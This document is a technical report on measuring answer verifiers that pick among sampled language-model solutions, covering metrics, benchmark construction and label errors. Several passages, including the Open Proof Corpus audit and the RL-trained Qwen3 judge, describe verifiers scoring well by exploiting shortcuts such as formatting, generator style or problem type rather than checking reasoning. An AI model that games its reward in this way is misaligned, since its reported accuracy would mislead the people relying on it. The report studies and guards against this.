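# How to measure the quality of a verifier that selects among sampled answers

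## What an answer verifier does and what can be measured

An answer verifier is a model or program that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct, without access to the right answer. Verifiers are mainly used with language models. A language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next fragment of text from probabilities it computes, so asking it the same question twenty times can produce twenty different solutions, some right and some wrong. Picking out the right ones gives better answers without changing the model, but uses more computation. Researchers call this test-time scaling because the extra computation happens when the model is used rather than when it is trained. The model that produces the solutions is the generator, and each solution is a candidate. A candidate normally contains some working and a final answer, though it can also be a proof or a piece of code.

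The current procedure dates from 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that large models of the time often failed to solve. The team sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a generator, labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, they again sampled 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest predicted probability of being correct. This improved results roughly as much as using a model thirty times larger would have.

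### One problem, eight candidates

In one GSM8K problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, less 20% because he buys those two as a bundle. The new services cost $10 + $16 = $26, so he saves $34. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a solution that overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that he saves $42. A trained verifier scored that solution 0.999 out of 1.

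Suppose a generator samples eight candidate solutions to this problem, and the $42 solution is the third. The other seven and their scores are made up.

| Candidate | Final answer | Working | Verifier score | Verdict at 0.5 | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $34 | sound | 0.93 | accept | correct |
| 2 | $30 | forgets the discount | 0.21 | reject | wrong |
| 3 | $42 | overlooks "each" | 0.999 | accept | wrong |
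| 4 | $34 | sound | 0.88 | accept | correct |
| 5 | $36 | discounts all three services | 0.35 | reject | wrong |
| 6 | $30 | forgets the discount | 0.08 | reject | wrong |
| 7 | $34 | sound | 0.62 | accept | correct |
| 8 | $26 | gives the new cost, not the saving | 0.04 | reject | wrong |

The verifier receives the problem and one candidate at a time and returns a score. A threshold, here 0.5, turns each score into a verdict. The system submits candidate 3, which has the highest score. An answer checker compares its answer, $42, with the reference answer, $34, and marks it wrong.

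The verifier judged seven of the eight candidates correctly, but the system still submitted a wrong answer. Three correct candidates were available, but the verifier gave its highest score to candidate 3, the one it misjudged. Had candidate 3 scored 0.70, that verdict would still have been wrong and the verifier would still have been right on seven of eight, but the system would have submitted candidate 1, which had the correct answer of $34.

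A verifier can be tested on whether it judges single candidates correctly and on whether it picks a correct candidate from a set. Doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on the other. The first test is scored over candidates and the second over problems, with each problem marked right or wrong according to the one answer submitted for it.

### The verifier and the answer checker

The answer checker in the last column has the reference answer, which the verifier lacks. The checker is part of the test, not the system under test, because a system that had the reference answer would not need to choose among candidates. The checker gives each candidate a label, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defines as 1 if the candidate's final answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Algebra software can decide the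 equivalence, and so can a language model. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), a paper on training such models, gives a prompt that instructs the model to compare only the final answer, take the reference as always correct, and pass a match whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The literature uses the word "verifier" both for programs that compare an answer with a reference and for programs that judge a solution without one. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) uses "reference-based verifiers" for what this report calls answer checkers. It addresses a real difficulty for these programs. Whether 1 + 3.14 counts as the same answer as 1 + π, for example, depends on the question and on how strict the marking is. But a high score on that task doesn't measure the ability to recognise a correct solution without a reference, so the first thing to check in a claim about a verifier's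 accuracy is whether the verifier was given a reference answer.

For programs, a set of tests can serve as the verifier or as the standard of correctness, and the two roles are easy to mix up. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of HumanEval, a collection of small programming tasks, as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the standard of correctness. Many programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. They point out that nobody would have seen these failures if the original tests had served as both. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) includes a condition in which a problem's public tests filter the candidates, while its public and private tests together decide correctness. In another condition, the full set also filters the candidates, which makes the verifier perfect by construction.

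### Kinds of verifier

Discriminative verifiers are language models with a small trained output layer, called the head, that returns a single number instead of text. Generative verifiers examine the candidate in writing and then give a verdict. Their score is usually the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes". Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and accept it if the outputs match the expected ones.

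Written reasoning and a bare score gave very different results on Tim's cable bill. Zhang and colleagues report that their generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning, identified the $8 bundle and gave the solution 0.0015, while the discriminative verifier, which outputs only a score, gave it 0.999. They chose this example to illustrate the difference. In another published example, a wrong solution about the equation of a line, the generative verifier gave 0.438 and the discriminative one 0.827, so the generative score was only slightly below the 0.5 threshold for rejecting the solution.

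Written reasoning also takes a lot of computation. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the computation needed to check 32 solutions to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The paper's discriminative verifier added 2% to the computation used to generate the solutions. Heimdall, a generative verifier, used over 50% more computation than generating the solutions did. Part of the difference comes from size, because the discriminative verifier was built from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and Heimdall from a 32-billion-parameter one.

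Other names for verifiers are common. "Reward model" often means a discriminative verifier, and an "LLM judge" is an off-the-shelf language model prompted to check answers, with no special training for the task. Proof checkers such as Lean differ from these because any formal proof they accept is valid. Stroebl and colleagues therefore class proof checkers as oracles, and unit tests and LLM judges as imperfect verifiers. Most problems, however, are not written in a form that Lean can check.

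### From scores to one submitted answer

The rule used above, which draws N candidates and submits the one with the highest score, is called best-of-N. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems on which the submitted candidate is correct. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, also require anyone using such a rule to state in advance how it breaks ties and what it submits when no candidate contains a usable answer.

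Rejection sampling uses verdicts instead. The system draws candidates one at a time and submits the first one the verifier accepts. If it draws the eight candidates in the order of the table, it submits candidate 1, which is correct. In a random order, each of the four accepted candidates is equally likely to come first, and three of them are correct, so the submitted answer is right three times in four. Best-of-8, with the same candidates and scores, is wrong every time. This is only one problem, and the pattern would reverse for a verifier whose most confident scores were its most reliable ones. But it shows that a verifier's measured performance can depend on the selection rule, so a performance figure is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

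Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses no verifier and submits the most frequent final answer. Here $34 has three votes, $30 has two, and the other answers have one each, so the vote selects the correct answer. The method requires that different samples can give the same answer, which rules out most proofs and programs, and it fails when the most common answer is wrong.

None of these rules can submit a correct candidate that the generator never produced. Coverage, or pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each draw is correct with probability p, the solve rate of the problem, then

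coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The formula applies to each problem separately, and using an average solve rate instead gives badly wrong results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an example from MATH, whose problems are harder than those of GSM8K. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has an average solve rate of 27%, which would mean 96% coverage at ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Using the measured solve rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

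Coverage sets the ceiling for best-of-N accuracy, and the gap between the two can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 candidates per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They selected answers by majority voting and with reward models, and the method that gained most over that range improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 candidates, nearly every problem had a correct solution among them, but that method failed to select it on more than half of the problems. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) call the difference between coverage and the selection method's success rate the generation-verification gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an old model, and the size of the gap may differ for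 other models.

Iyengar expresses the same relation by writing the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it if it exists. The verifier affects only the second factor. Its choice can't change the result when all eight candidates are wrong or all eight are right, so selection matters only on mixed problems, those with at least one correct and one wrong candidate.

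### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A verifier is right when it accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one, and wrong when it accepts an incorrect answer or rejects a correct one. At the threshold of 0.5, the eight candidates divide as follows.

| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) |
| Rejected | 0 (false negatives) | 4 (true negatives) |

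The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 3 out of 3. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, 1 out of 5. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, 3 out of 4. Both rates look down a column of the table, while precision looks along the top row and so mixes correct and wrong candidates in whatever proportion the generator supplied them. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, write it out with T for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate and p for the solve rate:

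precision = T·p / (T·p + F·(1 − p)).

With T = 1, F = 0.2 and p = 3/8 this gives 0.375 / 0.5, or 0.75, as the count did. It is also the accuracy of rejection sampling on the problem, since that rule submits an accepted candidate and nothing else. (Brown and colleagues use "precision" more loosely, for the ability to identify correct samples in a collection.)

All these figures depend on the threshold, and moving it produces a new set each time.

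| Threshold | Accepted candidates | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 0/3 | 1/5 | 0/1 |
| 0.90 | 1, 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.50 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 3/3 | 1/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 3/3 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 0 | all | 3/3 | 5/5 | 3/8 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. With this verifier, raising the threshold increases precision only up to 0.5. Above that, precision falls, and at 0.95 the only answer still accepted is wrong. Best-of-N operates at this strict end. According to Iyengar, submitting the top-scoring candidate replaces the average precision among accepted candidates with the precision at the top of the score range.

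AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three correct and five wrong candidates make fifteen pairs. The correct candidate scores higher in twelve of them and lower in the three that include candidate 3, so the AUC is 0.80. If candidate 3 scored 0.70 instead of 0.999, the correct candidate would score lower in only one pair, and the AUC would be 0.93.

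AUC is therefore the chance of picking the correct candidate when one is correct and one is wrong. Best-of-8 on Tim's problem is harder, because some correct candidate has to outscore all five wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given problem and number of candidates, best-of-N accuracy depends only on the solve rate and the entire ROC curve for that problem. With more than two candidates, the AUC is not enough to replace the full curve in determining that accuracy.

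## Choosing the problems and candidates for the test set

The same verifier can look good on one test set and poor on another because solve rates and ROC curves differ from problem to problem. Whoever builds the set chooses the problems, the generators that answer them, the number of candidates each generator draws, and the share of those candidates that is correct.

### Which problems to include

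Suppose a generator draws eight candidates for each of 100 problems. All eight are right on 40 problems, all eight are wrong on 30, and the other 30 problems are mixed. Every verifier succeeds on the 40 solved problems and fails on the 30 unsolved ones, so best-of-8 accuracy must lie between 40% and 70%, depending only on the verifier's choices on the mixed problems. If half of the candidates for the mixed problems are correct, picking at random gives 55% overall on average, while a verifier that picks correctly on 24 of the 30 gives 64%. This nine-point gain comes from raising accuracy on the mixed problems from 50% to 80%. An evaluation should therefore report how many of its problems are mixed, and give the accuracy on those separately.

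Unmixed problems still count towards the system's overall success rate. The unsolved ones also show how often the verifier accepts an answer when it should reject them all, which matters if the system may decline to answer.

Small sets can lose much of their value this way. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and experts graded every proof from 0 to 7. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, count a proof as correct from 6 points up. By that standard only 14 of the 29 problems have any correct proof, so the other 15 cannot separate a good verifier from a bad one. (They still count if the measure is the average grade of the selected proof, which is what Ma and colleagues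 used.)

With so few problems, chance has a large effect. If a verifier picks correctly on about 70% of mixed problems, the 95% margin of error is 24 percentage points with 14 of them and about 5 with 300. Drawing more candidates for the same 14 problems would not help much, because the main uncertainty is whether those 14 are typical.

Whether a problem is mixed also depends on the number of draws. With solve rate p and N candidates,

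chance that the problem is mixed = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

If a problem has a solve rate of 5%, the chance of sampling both correct and wrong candidates is 34% with eight candidates and 96% with 64. Problems with solve rates near 50% almost always have both, even with few candidates, but a random pick succeeds on about half of them. On problems with low solve rates, a verifier can improve more on a random pick, but there are also more wrong candidates it could select. The test set should therefore cover a wide range of solve rates.

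Recent problems are preferable to old ones because a verifier that has seen a problem's published answer can recognise a correct candidate without checking its reasoning. Ma and colleagues found that their three generators scored lower on problems published after the models' training data ended. The models may have seen the older problems in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

### Which generators, and how many candidates

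The wrong candidates should be mistakes that a generator really makes. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, instead had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to contain chosen types of error, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition. This gave them 83,456 labeled steps and control over the kind of error. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the set judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. This objection is decisive for testing selection, since the verifier will have to choose among the generator's own mistakes. An inserted-error set is still useful for finding which kinds of error a verifier misses.

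The test set has to include answers from the generator that the verifier will work with in practice, but one generator isn't enough, because the verifier may have learned that generator's habits of presentation. Models can also be unusually bad at judging their own work, as Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* for three of the four models they checked. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on graded proofs and raised its accuracy as a judge from 70.7% to 83.8%, but warned that the test proofs came from the same distribution as the training proofs, which might inflate the result. The model also improved on other data, though its accuracy there was lower. The test set should therefore include at least one generator that played no part in training the verifier, writing its prompt or setting its threshold.

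Each problem needs at least as many candidates as the largest N in the reported results. A larger pool also gives a better estimate of the problem's solve rate. If the true solve rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 35 percentage points with eight candidates and 12 with 64.

Every candidate in the pool needs a label, including those that earlier verifiers did not select. The Open Proof Corpus has 152 problems for testing selection, each with several proofs by OpenAI's o4-mini. For 60 of them, people graded all eight proofs. For the rest, they graded only the proofs that the selection methods under study had picked. A new verifier might well pick an ungraded proof, so only the 60 fully graded problems are safe to reuse.

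### Balanced sets and natural sets

A test set can be balanced, with equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates, or natural, with the proportions the generator produced. On a balanced set, a verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores exactly 50%, so accuracy is easy to interpret. A balanced set also measures the true positive rate and the false positive rate equally well, whereas a natural set of hard problems may have too few correct candidates to estimate the true positive rate well.

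Selection has to be tested on a natural set, which keeps correct and wrong candidates in the proportions in which they were sampled. A balanced set with four correct and four wrong candidates per problem gives every problem a solve rate of 50%, which also changes the verifier's precision. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 90% on a balanced set. On a problem with a solve rate of 5%, its precision is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, if it accepts correct and wrong candidates at the same rates as in the balanced set. Those rates are often different on hard problems.

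Balance over the whole set is not enough either. Take 200 candidates from two generators.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 80 | 20 |
| Generator B | 20 | 80 |

Half of the candidates are correct, but a program that recognises generator A's formatting and accepts only A's answers is right 80% of the time. Balancing correct and wrong candidates for each generator and each subject separately doesn't rule out such shortcuts. If A solves all the algebra problems and none of the geometry problems, and B does the reverse, each generator and each subject can be exactly 50% correct, but a program can still predict every label from the generator and subject together. To prevent this, the set needs equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates from each generator on each problem.

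### The audit of the Open Proof Corpus

Mahdavi and colleagues showed that such shortcuts exist in a real test set. The Open Proof Corpus holds out 292 proofs for testing judges, and 36% of them are correct. The team used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to convert each problem and its proof into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content and style. They then trained a two-layer neural network to predict from the embedding whether the proof was correct. The network was right on 75.34% of the test proofs, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, which read the proofs as a judge.

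They then wrote a rule that needs no training. It answers "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise it answers "correct" if it finds a row of three hyphens, which some models print as a dividing line, and "incorrect" if it doesn't. The rule scored 65.07%, above Qwen3-8B at 64.4% and GPT-4.1 at 61.4%.

Both halves of the rule depend on an imbalance in the data. Language models often failed at geometry, so rejecting every proof about a triangle was usually right. OpenAI's reasoning models produced more correct proofs than the others and consistently separated the sections of a proof with hyphens, so the hyphens indicated which models had written a proof and therefore whether it was likely to be correct.

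The rule barely beat answering "incorrect" every time, which would be right on about 64% of these proofs. Its two keywords together added about one point, or roughly three proofs out of 292. GPT-4.1 did worse than the constant answer, so comparing the rule with it mainly shows that plain accuracy is a poor measure on an unbalanced set. The neural network is better evidence that shortcuts can work, because it beat the constant answer by about 11 points, and a network of that size working from an embedding is very unlikely to have followed an olympiad proof. But GPT-5 scored 89.3% on the same proofs, far more than either shortcut can explain.

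As a remedy, Mahdavi and colleagues added a second test of problems with final answers. They had two models, GPT-OSS-120B and a large Qwen3 model, generate equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers for each problem. They argue that a judge that relies only on which model wrote a solution, the type of problem, or both will then do no better than chance. This holds only if the numbers are equal for each model on each problem, not just for the two models combined.

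Tracking precision on the balanced set changed their view of one of their own results. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict on a proof matched the human one. On 204 competition proofs, its precision rose from 23% to 54%. On the balanced set, where accepting at random gives 50%, precision rose only from 60% to 63%, which was within the variation between runs. The model also accepted only 17% of the solutions with correct answers, down from 67%. The team suspects that it had learned to spot the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at checking the mathematics.

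Balancing can't remove every shortcut. For example, a generator's wrong solutions may be longer than its correct ones to the same problem, and a verifier could select by length. Before using a test set, its builders can audit it for such shortcuts by training a small classifier on embeddings, length and formatting, and testing it on problems it hasn't seen. On a balanced set, the classifier should score close to 50%. A much higher score means that a verifier could do as well without checking any reasoning.

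### Benchmarks made from hard problems

Several public test sets use problems hard enough for strong generators to fail. They differ in what their labels mean, and few have enough candidates per problem to test selection.

Mahdavi and colleagues built Challenge-19 from the AIME and two university-run school competitions. They kept problems with integer answers that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once but less than 70% of the time, so with enough candidates from that model, every problem has both correct and incorrect solutions. An answer checker is enough to label the solutions, but it also marks a solution correct if faulty reasoning led to the right number. With 19 problems, one more success raises the accuracy by over five percentage points.

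The Open Proof Corpus is much larger and labels whole proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 graders who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They chose competitions so that models would succeed about half the time, and 43% of the proofs were correct. In one part of the corpus they kept only solutions with the correct final answer, so a judge has to find faults in the reasoning. Most problems come from high-school competitions. The graders sometimes disagreed, which limits how finely the set can rank strong judges.

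ProofBench, by Ma and colleagues, has finer labels, with grades from 0 to 7. Its main set has three proofs per problem, one from each of three models, so it cannot test selection from a larger pool. A separate set of 29 problems with 16 proofs each is meant for that. ProofBench's best-known results come from judges that had a reference solution and a marking scheme. OpenAI's o3 was off by an average of 0.96 points with this help and 1.68 points without it, and only the second figure applies to a verifier that has to work without the answer.

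Other benchmarks label the steps of a solution. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or found that there was none. Half of the 3,400 solutions reach the correct final answer, but 521 of those 1,700 contain a faulty step. The share of correct-answer solutions with a faulty step rises from 3.5% for grade-school problems to 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the benchmark's four sources. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers can therefore contain many more faulty solutions than sound ones. ProcessBench also consists mostly of problems with a single final answer, and its solutions come from models that are now old. It is still in use, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes its F1 score as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on fully correct ones, so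 a verifier that accepts everything scores zero.

Pandit and colleagues made Hard2Verify to test verifiers on solutions from stronger generators. They took 80 problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later and collected one solution per problem from each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Removing unusable responses left 200 solutions. Annotators marked every step, counting a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. One step-scoring model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The two benchmarks differ in their problems, generators and marking rules, so the drop can't be attributed to harder problems alone.

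On Hard2Verify, too, a verifier can gain accuracy by recognising which model wrote a solution. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are correct throughout, so a verifier that recognised its style and rejected everything it wrote would be right on 94% of them. The set also has at most one solution per problem from each generator, so it provides little evidence about how well a verifier chooses among many samples from the same model.

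Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *PRIME*, which covers university mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. They started from over seven million textbook and exam problems and discarded those without a clear, checkable answer. To catch errors in the textbook answers, they kept a problem only if at least one of three strong models agreed with its answer. This also removed problems whose textbook answers were correct but which all three models got wrong. Several models then each wrote one solution per problem, and 18 experts labeled both the final answer and the solution as a whole. The verifier sees the reference answer, so *PRIME* tests whether it notices a flawed derivation, not whether it can recognise a correct answer on its own.

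| Benchmark | Size | What the labels mark | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge-19 | 19 problems | final answer | Qwen3-30B-A3B: precision 60% on a balanced set |
| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems | whole proof, correct or not | GPT-5: accuracy 89.3%, or 90.8% by majority of five verdicts |
| ProofBench | 435 proofs of 145 problems | grade from 0 to 7 | o3: average error 1.68 points without reference material |
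| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | first wrong step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B: F1 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions with 1,860 steps | every step | GPT-5.4: balanced F1 85.3 on steps |
| PRIME | 2,530 solutions | final answer, and whole solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro: accuracy 88.6% with the reference answer |

These scores cannot be compared across rows because they use different measures. Most date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The Hard2Verify score is from August 2026. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it with the benchmark's original prompt. Pandit and colleagues had reported 85.8 for the older GPT-5 with the same prompt. With only 200 solutions, a difference of half a point is not meaningful. When Wang, Singh and colleagues used a longer prompt of their own, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7.

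### What difficulty filtering removes

Wang, Guo and colleagues applied one more filter to PRIME to select solutions that are hard to judge. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge each solution eight times and dropped those on which all eight verdicts agreed, so that experts would not have to label solutions that any verifier would judge correctly.

Eight identical verdicts can all be wrong. If the model accepts a particular wrong solution with probability a, the solution stays in the set with probability 1 − a^8 − (1 − a)^8.

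| Chance that the model accepts the wrong solution | Chance that the filter keeps it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

The filter keeps almost every solution on which the model is uncertain and removes almost every one that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Best-of-N is most vulnerable to these confident mistakes, such as the $42 solution to Tim's cable bill.

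GPT-OSS-120B itself scored 81.6% on PRIME. The filter had removed solutions that were easy for the model to judge, which lowers its score. It had also removed solutions the model consistently misjudged, which raises its score. Without labels for the discarded solutions, we can't tell which effect is larger. Verifiers that resemble GPT-OSS-120B have the same problem to some degree, since they probably make some of the same errors. PRIME can still measure how well a verifier handles doubtful cases, but not how often it is confidently wrong.

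Challenge-19 avoids this by filtering problems on the generator's solve rate. No verifier's verdict affects which solutions stay, so errors of every kind remain. However, the choice of problems depends on one generator, and a weaker model might never solve any of them. Where labels are expensive and some filtering by a verifier is unavoidable, the builders can keep a random tenth of the unanimous cases and count each one ten times. This keeps confident mistakes in the results in the right proportion but widens the margin of error.

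### A worked specification

Suppose a team wants to test a verifier for competition problems with numerical answers and report best-of-N accuracy up to N = 32. Generator A is the model the team will use in practice, Generator B comes from another developer, and Generator C comes from a third developer and is held out. The numbers below describe one reasonable design, not an established standard.

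The team starts with a pilot in which each generator answers each of 2,000 recent problems 16 times. For each generator, the team then picks 300 problems with estimated solve rates spread evenly between 10% and 90%. The three lists may differ, because a problem that one generator solves only sometimes may be trivial for another. If a list has fewer than 300 problems, the team adds problems to the pilot.

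The team draws fresh candidates for the test rather than reusing the pilot's, and estimates the solve rates again. A problem chosen with two correct answers out of 16 in the pilot may have a true solve rate of 3%, which the pilot overestimated by chance.

| Part | Problems | Candidates per problem | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 100 each for A and B | 64 | choosing the prompt and threshold |
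| Selection test | 300 each for A, B and C | 64, natural mix | best-of-N accuracy on mixed problems |
| Verdict test | the same 300 for each generator | 2 correct and 2 wrong, drawn from the 64 | true and false positive rates |
| Workload sample | 300 at random, for A only | 64, natural mix | overall accuracy and share of mixed problems |

No development problem may appear in any other part, even with answers from a different generator. The verdict test is balanced between correct and incorrect candidates within each problem and each generator. At a solve rate of 10%, 64 draws contain at least two correct candidates 99% of the time, so few problems drop out. The workload sample is not filtered by solve rate, so it shows what users would experience and includes the problems with solve rates under 10% that the selection test leaves out.

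The team tests the verifier on generator C's candidates only after fixing the prompt and threshold and finishing any training. If the verifier is clearly worse at selecting among C's candidates than among A's and B's when solve rates are similar, some of its apparent skill probably came from familiarity with A and B.

The selection test and the workload sample together require 76,800 verifier scores. If that is too many, the team should reduce the candidates to 32 per problem before removing any problems.

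A test set of proofs has to be much smaller, because people have to label the proofs. Labeling the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify took over 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours each. At that rate, labeling the selection test alone would take 144,000 hours. Sixty problems with eight proofs each, as in the Open Proof Corpus, would take about 1,200 hours. Even if all 60 problems had both correct and incorrect proofs, a selection accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

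## Checking the labels that candidates are scored against

Every measurement of a verifier depends on the labels, and a label can be wrong in several ways. The reference answer may be wrong or incomplete. The answer checker may reject a correct answer because of its format, or accept a wrong answer that is close to the reference. A human grader may overlook an error in a proof. A candidate may also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, in which case the correct label depends on whether the evaluation covers only the final answer or the whole solution.

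### Wrong reference answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard problems, written and vetted by mathematicians for the research institute Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the full set, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts by the news aggregator backlist.

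An error can be in the question rather than the reference answer, so fewer than 42% of the reference answers may have been wrong. Even a small share matters, because the checker marks every correct candidate wrong when the reference is wrong, and drawing more candidates doesn't help. The problem looks unsolved if no candidate matches the wrong reference. If one does, the problem looks very hard but appears to have both correct and incorrect candidates, and a verifier can score on it only by choosing a wrong answer.

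Selecting hard problems increases the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 problems have a wrong reference, and the generator reliably solves 900. If a team keeps only the problems on which the generator's answers mostly disagree with the reference, it keeps the 100 hard problems and about 18 easy ones with wrong references. The share of wrong references rises from 2% to 17%. Requiring at least one candidate to match the reference, as Challenge-19 does, removes some of these problems, but not those where a candidate made the same mistake as the reference.

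This pattern also helps to find the errors. On a sound problem, stronger models match the reference more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for the opposite in the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark items. They fitted two curves to each item, one in which the chance of matching the reference rises towards certainty as models get stronger, and one in which it falls towards zero. They ranked the items by how much better the falling curve fitted. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels, though language models again decided which labels were wrong.

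Land and Bikel also found GSM8K errors that later benchmarks had copied, so a reference answer can be wrong even if it comes from an established dataset. Their method can't detect an error that strong models share. It may also flag a sound problem on which strong models all make the same mistake, so a person has to judge each flagged problem.

### Answers that the checker misjudges

Rule-based checkers, which compare two answers by fixed rules, rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. The answers were labelled by GPT-4o, which agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,000. Precision was above 99%, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the challenging Skywork-OR1 dataset. A checker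 may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger generators.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies and put the average recall (true positive rate) of rule-based checkers at 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions.

Many of the false rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote about 5,000 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and tested four checker configurations on them. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on half of them. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These rates don't measure how many real candidates get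 a wrong label, because models don't produce such variants in the same proportions. But since labels can depend on the checker's configuration, others can reproduce them only if the evaluation report includes the checker, its version and its settings.

One of Xin's four checkers also accepted near misses. It tolerated a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one once the reference reached 10,000. That does no harm on AIME, where answers are integers below 1,000, but it makes the checker unusable for a counting problem with a six-digit answer.

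False rejections are especially damaging to a selection test. Suppose all eight candidates for a problem are correct and the checker independently has a 10% chance of rejecting each one. It then has a 57% chance of rejecting some and accepting others. The problem counts as mixed although every choice is right, and the verifier's score depends on whether it selects an answer in a notation the checker accepts. In practice the misses cluster, and Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight samples for the same problem. Clustering means that fewer problems are affected, but each affected problem has more wrong labels.

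Language models recognise more equivalent forms of an answer than rule-based checkers do, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. For MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model on the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some models are too strict instead. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, in a test whose wrong answers were artificial corruptions. Models can also accept answers with no content. Llama-3-70B accepted replies consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time, so a trial of a model-based checker should include a few answers like these.

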